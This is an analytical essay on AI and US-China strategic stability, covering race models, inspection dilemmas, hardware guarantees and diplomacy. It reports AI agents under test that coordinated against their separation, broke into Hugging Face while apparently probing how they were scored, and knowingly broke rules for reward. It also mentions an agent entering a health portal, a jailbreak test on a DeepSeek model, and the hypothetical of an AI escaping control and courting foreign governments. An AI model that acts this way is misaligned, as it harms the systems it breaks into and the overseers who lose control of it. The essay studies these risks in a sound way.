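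The experiments do show what kinds of bad advice an AI system could give. An AI adviser that never suggests a concession is dangerous even if it can't launch weapons, because the leader may see only the options it lists. In October 1962, Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne's 21 games suggest that none of his three models would have chosen such a concession.

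The harm from bad AI advice depends on whether people follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares future officers at the US Military Academy with members of the public, notes that there has been little research on whether soldiers trust automated advice too much. They might instead trust it too little. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI could reduce conflict because it may be less prone to emotion and to the limits of human thinking. A good AI adviser in 1983 might have reached Petrov's conclusion faster than he did. But a government cannot easily know beforehand whether its AI adviser is good, and Rendall and colleagues point out that an adversary could manipulate the AI with carefully chosen inputs.

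### Agents that act without orders

An AI adviser leaves the decision to attack to a person, but AI agents can attack without anyone deciding that they should. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks.

In August 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so helps them earn a reward.

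Working out who was responsible took some time. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably done it, and then moved to contain them. The detailed reports came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

In another 2026 incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. This one involved a foreign government's services, but Australia had little reason to suspect that the United States was starting a war, because the two countries are allies and a health portal has nothing to do with weapons.

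### The same break-in at a military network

Now suppose the agents had broken into a network that China uses to command its missile forces, though they might not have been able to. Chinese analysts would see hundreds of intruders working together. Even if they correctly traced the attack to an American company, they would not know whether anyone had ordered it.

Suppose Beijing then asked Washington for an explanation on 14 July. American officials would say they had nothing to do with the attack, believing that was true. Six days later they would have to admit that it had come from an American company. To Chinese leaders, it might look as if Washington had changed its story after China found the evidence.

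The true explanation would also sound ridiculous to a Chinese general, who would have to believe that 700 AI agents had entered a nuclear command network to find out how somebody was grading a test. The best evidence for this would be OpenAI's private records of the agents' messages and reasoning. The United States would have to decide quickly whether to show China these records, which might reveal secrets about the most capable American AI.

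China's judgment would depend on the context as much as on the evidence. Suppose that in calm times, an ordered attack on this network and an accidental one are equally likely. If China detects a break-in, there is a 50 percent chance that it was an accident. During a crisis over Taiwan, an ordered attack might become 20 times as likely while accidents stayed as common as before. The chance that the same break-in was an accident would then be 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Chinese analysts could reason correctly and still mistake a real accident for an ordered attack, at a time when that mistake would do the most harm.

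The same would be true if Chinese AI agents broke into an American network. American analysts might be even less willing to believe it was an accident if they assumed that the Communist Party controlled everything a Chinese AI company did.

Accidents like this could help keep the peace, because once governments know that AI agents sometimes attack without orders, a leader who doesn't want to retaliate can accept that explanation without looking weak. But a government that had ordered an attack could give the same explanation. If every state blamed its cyberattacks on runaway agents, nobody would believe the one that was telling the truth. Washington and Beijing can send explanations through the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, but they won't have one to send until the company has worked out what happened.

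A single break-in would be unlikely to start a nuclear war. Chinese leaders would know that retaliating could destroy their country, and if their missiles still worked, they could wait and still be able to retaliate later. The risk would be highest if the agents disabled part of the command system during a crisis, because leaders might then think they were about to lose the ability to retaliate.

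### A danger both governments share

An AI that escapes human control could harm both the United States and China. This gives each country a reason to want the other's AI to be safe, which is unusual between military rivals. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to be able to prevent an unauthorized missile launch, even though it did not want Soviet missiles to be more accurate.

Whether this leads to restraint depends partly on how much each country's own haste adds to the danger. In Tan's model, the chance of a catastrophe was the same whichever country went first, so fear of it gave neither a reason to slow down alone. Suppose instead that each country that rushes adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing control, which would mean a loss of 200 for each country. A country that rushes then adds 10 to its own expected loss. If taking the lead is worth 15, and falling behind means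 a loss of 15, both countries will rush. Neither then gains a lead, and each has an expected loss of 20.

If losing control would harm each country by 400, a country's own rushing would add 20 to its expected harm, which is more than the lead is worth. Each would then slow down even if the other kept racing. If the harm were 200, each would still slow down as long as rushing added more than 7.5 percentage points to the risk. So leaders who thought the danger was large enough would slow down without needing to trust each other, while those who thought it was smaller would need an agreement and a way to check compliance.

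Leaders may not see the danger that way. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, only 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more. Officials could also believe that only the other country's AI is dangerous. A Chinese official could read about Hugging Face and conclude that American companies are careless, without asking whether Chinese AI agents might do the same thing.

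A runaway AI might also divide the two governments. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send copies of itself to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race might accept. It would be more likely to refuse if it already had reason to think the AI would betray it too, so evidence about loss of control is worth sharing even with a rival.

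Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other attempts at cooperation fail. Such research would make whichever country deployed superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. But some safety research also makes AI more useful. A method that gets agents to follow orders reliably would help prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but it would also make agents better at attacking a military network when ordered to.

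## Is a lead for one side safer than equality?

Most of the dangers examined so far would also exist if one country were well ahead. Its AI agents could still break into a foreign network without orders, and its rival could misread the attack. The case for Amodei's view therefore has to show both that two equal AI powers might go to war and that a lead for one side would be safer. Whether it would be depends on how large the lead is and what the leader does with it.

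### How far ahead is the United States?

Researchers often measure the gap as the number of months between the release of a new Chinese model and that of the earliest American model that did as well on tests. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Newer estimates mostly fall inside that range. One comes from CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, and another from AISI, reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives two more, from Mozilla and Epoch AI. Some of these estimates cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

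| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Chinese open-weight models and the best closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the best models of any kind | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | The Chinese model GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

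The gap can change quickly. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September newer American models had pushed it to ninth, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026).

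In late November the best Chinese model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. According to Tom's Hardware, the gap could grow to nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American companies are trying to stop distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is 28 percent below Claude Fable 5.2's, but other reports make the gap sound trivial. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October.

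Percentages like these depend on the scale. Leaderboards based on people's votes often use chess-style ratings. If the leader is rated about 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, so voters prefer its answer to the other model's about 56 percent of the time. Two models that close could still be many months apart on hard problems that voters rarely ask about.

An official in Beijing who follows the percentages and an official in Washington who follows the months could reach very different conclusions about who is winning, even though both have accurate numbers. Amodei worries about this kind of disagreement, which here arises from public information.

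### Why equal models would not mean parity

The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, and their share was falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. If the shares hadn't changed, Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 1 million H100s and the five American companies about 14 million.

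The 14 to 1 ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because Chinese companies also use chips that they rent abroad or smuggle in. An older count by Epoch AI, based on where large groups of chips were located in May 2025, put about three-quarters of the total in the United States and 15 percent in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. Ten to one is a reasonable round number between the two.

China can't easily close this gap with its own chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, cites an analysis projecting that China's Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Stanford HAI (2026) is slightly more favorable to China, describing Huawei's share of the world total as small but growing.

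Suppose China steals the best American model tomorrow. The models would be equal, but if the United States had enough chips to run 50 million geniuses, China could run only 5 million. If each genius had the same small daily chance of finding a way into the other side's command network, and the Americans could expect to find one in 10 days, the Chinese could expect to take 100. The models probably wouldn't stay equal either, because developers need chips to test new ideas and American companies could run ten times as many experiments.

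Having more geniuses matters less for some tasks. If 5 million could check all the software in China's nuclear forces within a month, another 45 million would add little to China's safety. China could also make better use of its AI than the United States does. It installs more industrial robots than any other country, which might help it build drones. Anthropic warns that faster adoption by Chinese industry and armed forces could outweigh the disadvantage of a weaker model. So the United States has a modest lead in models and a large one in chips, but the balance in military use, the last component of parity, is much harder to judge.

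### The case for staying ahead

Amodei wants to preserve this lead. Patel had a point when he called Amodei's reasoning "a fully general argument against the diffusion of AI technology". If uncertainty about which AI would win a fight leads to war, we should worry about any two countries with powerful AI, even Britain and France. The argument only makes sense for countries that already have something to fight about.

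Amodei granted that AI will spread eventually, but argued that "the initial conditions matter" because countries will at some point negotiate rules for it. He would rather see a coalition of democracies in the stronger position during those negotiations than the United States alone.

Patel wasn't convinced there would be such a moment. He thought everybody's AI might keep improving, with nobody knowing in advance who would gain most. He noted that the internet had turned out to favor authoritarian governments more than people expected. He also thought the West had been right to trade with China in the 1970s and 1980s, because more than a billion people became much better off. Amodei replied that democracies could sell authoritarian countries the cures that AI discovers, but not chips or data centers. He expects economic growth to come easily once AI is powerful, but thinks political freedom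 will be much harder to secure.

If AI will spread anyway, a lead only postpones a world with two AI powers. Whether the delay makes anyone safer depends on how the leader uses the time. It could repair its computer networks, learn to control its AI systems or reach an agreement with its rival. A leader that did none of this would eventually face the same dangers with more powerful AI on both sides.

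*2028* describes how the United States could use a lead over China. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing chip controls more strictly and stopping distillation. A breakthrough by American AI companies in 2028 would then not reach China until 2029 or 2030. The argument for a lead is strong in cyber defense, because a year's head start would cover much of the time it takes to install fixes in power stations and weapons.

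In Anthropic's other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies are already less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

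These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese AI, but they don't show that a bigger lead would make American companies more careful. According to Tom's Hardware, nearly every major Western developer now ranks between Anthropic and the best Chinese model. If China fell two years behind, Anthropic would still have OpenAI, Google and Meta close behind it. The United States was already ahead when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make it wrong.

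Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought the United States could use part of its lead to make AI safe. For example, a country that was 12 months ahead could spend 6 of them on safety research and still finish first. Washington would then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. It assumes that China wouldn't start a preventive war while falling behind, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. A lead makes caution easier, but the American government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety. The Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about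 whether superintelligence would share human goals.

### How the lead looks from Beijing

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. A Chinese official could see the same advantage as a threat, because for a year or two American hackers would have much better tools than Chinese defenders. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. An American company built it first, so China has the same worry about the United States. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords when the other side set up "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

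An American lead creates a security dilemma because it makes China feel unsafe even as it makes Americans feel safe. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, expressed this fear in an article that Sowetan describes. He named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to turn software flaws into weapons, and warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system. The fear for the political system would remain even if China's missiles were perfectly secure, and Amodei's hope that AI might dissolve authoritarian governments from within is unlikely to ease it.

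Chinese diplomats have argued against a lead for anyone. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked countries, especially major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage", partly because doing so could lead to miscalculation. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes using technological monopolies to hold other countries back.

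A country that is behind has an obvious interest in saying this. At home, though, China set a goal in its 2017 national AI plan of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. So the diplomatic texts are good evidence of how China sees an American lead, but weak evidence of how it would behave with a lead of its own.

Chinese scholars don't necessarily share Amodei's fear of a world with two leading powers. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University predicted such a world in his 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Age of Uneasy Peace*. He expected a tense rivalry, largely over trade and technology, in which a direct war between the United States and China remained very unlikely. But he wrote before AI could find hundreds of security flaws in a web browser, and he didn't consider whether AI might weaken nuclear deterrence.

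China may not be racing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that China doesn't talk or act in public as if it were trying to get there first, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh blames the story of a race "almost entirely" on people and companies associated with the United States, some of whom may believe it. If American leaders act on that story, China may feel it has to race.

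### Could winning the race be self-defeating?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue more generally in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the beliefs that make a race for superintelligence look worthwhile also make it look disastrous. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, the rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes, and the leader may be unable to control something so powerful. Without the prospect of dominance, there is much less reason to rush.

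This argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who expected superintelligence to be decisive, but less well against someone who expects AI to be very useful without being decisive. For example, an extra year could help the United States protect its power grid without giving it any way to disarm China. Anthropic seems to be somewhere between these two views. It calls the word "race" misleading because there is no finish line, but it wants an advantage large enough to shape the rules for the whole world.

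In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate the losers completely, and they think cooperation could deliver most of the same benefits with much less risk. They later wrote "Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race" with Rendall, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent warnings.

Katzke and Futerman also worry about what the winner's government might do at home. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. AI could also free an American president who controlled the only superintelligence from the need for people's cooperation, which democratic governments depend on too. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and officials can insist on obeying a court. If AI did their jobs and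 did whatever the president wanted, an election might not be enough to remove him.

Equality wouldn't prevent this either, but it would limit the damage if only one of the two powers became a dictatorship. A dictator with the world's only superintelligence might be able to control other countries, but probably not if a rival had an equal one.

### When would both countries slow down?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how the size of a lead affects whether countries race. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and Dung is also one of its authors. In the model, a leader and a laggard each choose either to race toward superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. Humans have a 15 percent chance of losing control of the winner's AI if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused.

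Winning safely is worth 1, and a country that loses safely gets 1 − W, so W measures the winner's advantage. Losing control costs each country C. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is how uncertain the outcome is. A country can improve its odds by racing while the other pauses. When σ is 0.1, for instance, doing so raises an even chance of winning to 82 percent.

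The laggard therefore has a reason to race even if the leader pauses. It will pause too only if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

The leader, for its part, will pause while the laggard races only if

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

As P rises, the first threshold goes up and the second goes down, so a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to be careful and the laggard more willing to gamble. The table applies the formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

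| Cost of losing control (C) | Even chances | Leader has a 70% chance | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | Both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

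Both countries pause when they think losing control would be bad enough, and both race when they think it would be fairly mild. The size of the lead changes what they do only in the middle rows.

Suppose the cost is 2. If both countries race, the chance of losing control is 15 percent. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, it pauses. The laggard then races and wins about a third of the time, so the chance of losing control falls to about 5 percent. Two equal countries face no risk if they trust each other and pause, and a 15 percent risk if they don't. Equality is therefore safer than this large lead only if the chance that both pause is above two-thirds.

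This partly supports Anthropic's case for a long lead, but a modest lead can be worse than none. With a 70 percent chance of winning, the leader isn't secure enough to pause while its rival races, and the laggard wants to race whatever the leader does. Roussel and colleagues say that racing dominates when the two sides are nearly equal, but by their formulas the temptation to race peaks when the leader has about a 79 percent chance of winning. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of seven months into a chance of winning, so we can't use the model to determine whether the American lead is large or modest in this sense.

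Changing the other assumptions can matter more than changing the lead. If the loser kept 30 percent of the prize, two equal countries could agree to pause once C reached about 0.8, instead of 1.6. If σ doubled to 0.2, they would pause without needing to trust each other once C reached 2.2, instead of 8.9. This second threshold falls because a country has little reason to rush when it can't be confident that rushing will win.

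The model assumes that a country that pauses can still win and that its AI is then perfectly safe, which favors pausing. It also assumes that each side knows the exact size of the gap, which the published estimates suggest is unrealistic. More importantly, it assumes that neither side can attack the other. In reality, a laggard could choose sabotage or war instead of racing, and a large lead might make that choice more likely.

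Roussel and colleagues think that leaders increasingly see losing control as more harmful, which would make a pause more likely. They cite polls, such as one in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. But American polls are weak evidence about the Chinese government. Roussel and colleagues also mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence shortly after a public call to ban it.

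### Do equals fight more often?

In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), the political scientist Stuart Bremer compared pairs of states in each year from 1816 to 1965. War was less likely when one state was at least about ten times stronger than the other, though sharing a border or lacking an alliance made more difference. *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972), which Bremer wrote with J. David Singer and John Stuckey, looked at the great powers as a group. In the nineteenth century there was less war when power was more evenly spread among them, but in the twentieth there was less when a few of them held most of it.

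Even if unequal pairs fight less, the weaker state isn't necessarily safe. It may give in because it knows it would lose. This fits Fearon's account of bargaining, in which both sides prefer a settlement that reflects their strength. An American lead could keep the peace in the same way, provided Chinese leaders agreed they were far behind and could accept American demands.

These studies also provide little evidence about nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons existed only in the last two decades of the period Bremer covered. The index of national power he used counts population, soldiers, military spending, energy, and iron and steel. By that index, China overtook the United States in the 1990s, when the American armed forces were far stronger. The index also leaves out whether a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, but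 both can almost certainly retaliate, so the ratio is a poor guide to whether either would attack.

Nuclear powers have fought each other directly only a few times, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999, so the evidence has to come from individual cases rather than statistics. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. By 1972 the two were roughly equal, and they signed their first agreements to limit nuclear arms. Equality didn't end the danger. The United States put its nuclear forces on alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and Petrov's false alarm came in 1983. But the earlier American lead hadn't made the Soviet Union cautious either. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

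## What could make a world of two AI powers more stable?

After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers stopped relying on the balance of weapons alone. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which could help during a false alarm. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defenses, which helped each side feel sure that it could retaliate. Each measure dealt with only one danger, and the same is true of the measures people propose for AI.

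| Danger | Measure | What it would take | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A disarming first strike** | Protect submarines, missile trucks and command networks | Money and time, but no agreement | The rival mistakes protection for preparation to attack |
| **Disagreement about who is ahead** | Inspections, and chips that prove how their owners use them | Hardware that both sides trust | Inspectors find targets as well as violations |
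| **A sudden shift in power** | Agreed limits on the pace of AI development | A way to check compliance | One side cheats, or refuses to stay behind |
| **An accident that looks like an attack** | An incident channel | Companies that report quickly, and officials who answer | Nobody believes the message |

### Protecting retaliation without looking threatening

A country can take only the first of these measures without its rival's consent. The United States can vary its submarines' patrol routes, China can build more decoy trucks, and both can have their best AI models search their own command networks for flaws. The command networks probably deserve priority, because one flaw there could disable many weapons at once.

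Protection can backfire if it looks like preparation for an attack. An American missile submarine in the middle of the Pacific makes retaliation more certain. Near the Chinese coast, the same submarine could hit missile trucks in their garrisons within about ten minutes. Washington could promise to keep its submarines far away, but it couldn't easily prove it was keeping that promise without revealing where they were.

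Governments could also promise not to undermine each other's deterrents. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this a kind of sovereignty guarantee. They think a treaty on a known technology such as missile defense would be relatively feasible, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent. But a treaty can't list technologies that AI has yet to invent, so inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research effort. By the time a new threat appeared, the weaker country might also have fallen too far behind to respond.

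### Why inspections can expose targets

The submarine problem is an example of a wider dilemma. In their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may help their government attack. If any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating is also dangerous, two countries may fail to reach a deal they both want. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed some of those services' buildings.

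Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the computing power used to train any one model, and American inspectors want to check a data center in northern China. Satellites can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. An inspector inside can count the chips and see how they are connected, which is a useful clue because training makes large numbers of chips exchange data constantly. But the inspector will also notice that all the cooling water passes through one pump house. An American planner would then know how to shut down the whole site with one missile, or with malicious software for the pumps.

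This could prevent a deal. In an example with invented numbers, a country gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 50 if inspectors catch it, so cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is above 37.5 percent. The deal is worth 10 to the country that hosts the inspectors, and that country would lose 100 if an attack on its data center succeeded. It will therefore accept inspections only if they raise the chance of a successful attack by less than 10 percentage points.

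| Type of inspection | Chance of catching a violation | Added chance of a successful attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10% | 0 points | Too weak |
| Meters on the power lines | 30% | 2 points | Too weak |
| Inspectors inside the building | 60% | 15 points | Too revealing |
| Inspectors who can also examine the software | 90% | 40 points | Too revealing |

No type of inspection works, even though both countries would be better off with the deal. But suppose the host keeps spare computing capacity elsewhere, so that losing this data center would reduce its payoff by only 50. It can then tolerate up to 20 points of added risk, and inspectors can enter the building. Dispersing data centers therefore makes inspection easier to accept. This is awkward for supporters of MAIM, who want data centers to be both open to verification and vulnerable to sabotage.

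The other way out is to find a type of inspection that catches violations and reveals almost nothing else.

### Chips that prove how they are used

Aarne and Petrie's answer is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a proposed device that would let an AI chip prove how its owner has used it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned their study. The device would work roughly like this:

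1. The manufacturer pairs the AI chip with a small security chip called a guarantee processor, which monitors what the AI chip does.
2. A secure enclosure seals the two together. If someone tampers with it, the device disables itself.
3. The guarantee processor produces proof of a specific claim, such as that the chip has taken part in no training run above the agreed limit. Ideally, the proof reveals nothing about the model, the data or the customers.
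4. If the governments want more than proof, the guarantee processor can also enforce the limit by refusing to run a computation that would break it.

Proof covers only what a chip has done so far. A government could stop providing it at any time, though its rival would at least notice. Enforcement also gives some assurance about the future, because even a smuggled chip would still block uses that break the rules.

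Each government would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the device. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. For countries that can't trust a common design, Aarne and Petrie suggest two guarantee processors, one from each side. The device would lock if their outputs didn't match, though both sides would still have to trust the part that compares them. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other.

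Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined 1 in 1,000, a country that slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production would have about a 63 percent chance of getting caught. With 10,000 devices the chance would be nearly 100 percent, but with 10 it would be only 1 percent. Such sampling is good protection against secretly training a large model, which takes thousands of chips, but poor protection against theft, because a spy might need only one compromised device to extract a finished model.

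Another weakness is that a new chip design would not change the chips that already exist. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, followed by inspections and, where possible, retrofits. If a government hid 1 percent of the world's total, it would have the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s for a secret project. Intelligence agencies would look for the project's electricity supply and missing researchers, as they have looked for secret nuclear sites.

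Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of the system could grow fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. In the meantime, governments would have a better idea of what their rivals were doing, but would be unwise to stake their survival on that knowledge.

### What a balance-of-power guarantee would involve

Sealed chips could show that a country was respecting a limit, but governments would still have to agree on what to limit. In one version, they would cap the computation used in any single training run. The guarantee processors would count the computation across all the chips working together, and each government would receive proof that the other had stayed below the cap.

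A limit on model size would keep either country from leaping ahead by building one enormous model. It wouldn't stop progress in algorithms, though, and AI systems increasingly contribute to that progress. With about ten times China's computing power, the United States could run about ten times as many AI researchers without exceeding the limit.

To close that gap, the two governments would have to limit their total stocks of AI chips. Aarne and Petrie think good tracking of the chip supply chain would be enough for this, without special hardware. Agreeing on a limit would be much harder, because the United States would lose its largest advantage if the limit were equal, and China would have to accept its largest disadvantage permanently if the limit preserved the ten-to-one ratio.

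Governments could instead limit what the models can do, but they would need tests that a developer couldn't cheat on by making a model hide its abilities. They could also require the leading country to share its best model. The leader could install it on sealed chips in the other country. The other government could then use the model privately but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader couldn't take it back. China would then have an equally good model but still far fewer copies of it.

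Aarne and Petrie's boldest option is a mutual veto. Each side's chips would need regular permission from the other side to keep running, so a country that was falling behind could make the other slow down. They compare it to a less explosive form of MAIM.

In a crisis, though, either government could use its veto as a weapon. If Washington could switch off half of China's AI and Beijing could switch off half of America's, each would have a reason to do it first. The governments could reduce this temptation with a rule that any country that refused permission would automatically lose its own. That would help only if neither had a large stock of military chips outside the system.

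### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy so far is much less ambitious. At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they added a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which differ in a few details.

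| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Purpose of the channel** | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry said more cautiously that it "respects the US side's wording", according to a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and China's own text kept the term AI. The difference in wording is probably harmless, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but it could later give either side an excuse not to report an incident involving an AI well short of superintelligence.

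On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), from Head Topics, reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

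Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

If Bessent is right, this covers much more than the 2024 Lima statement, which dealt with nuclear weapons. It is also much less well documented, since no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's remark is about AI in general, and China could endorse it without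 changing how its armed forces use AI.

Neither government has defined a "major" operation. A cyberattack on a command network might not count, and having an officer approve a week of drone strikes in advance might count as involving a person. Checking compliance would be even harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that sealed chips inside drones might one day prove that a human has to approve certain actions, but they call the idea speculative. An army could also replace the chips once a war began.

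Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but didn't say what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told NBC that both leaders favored at least minimal limits, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

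By the end of November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders' next opportunity is the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but the meeting produced no major breakthrough.

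### What an incident channel needs

The channel could help most with accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but the governments haven't said which incidents it covers. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer at each end.

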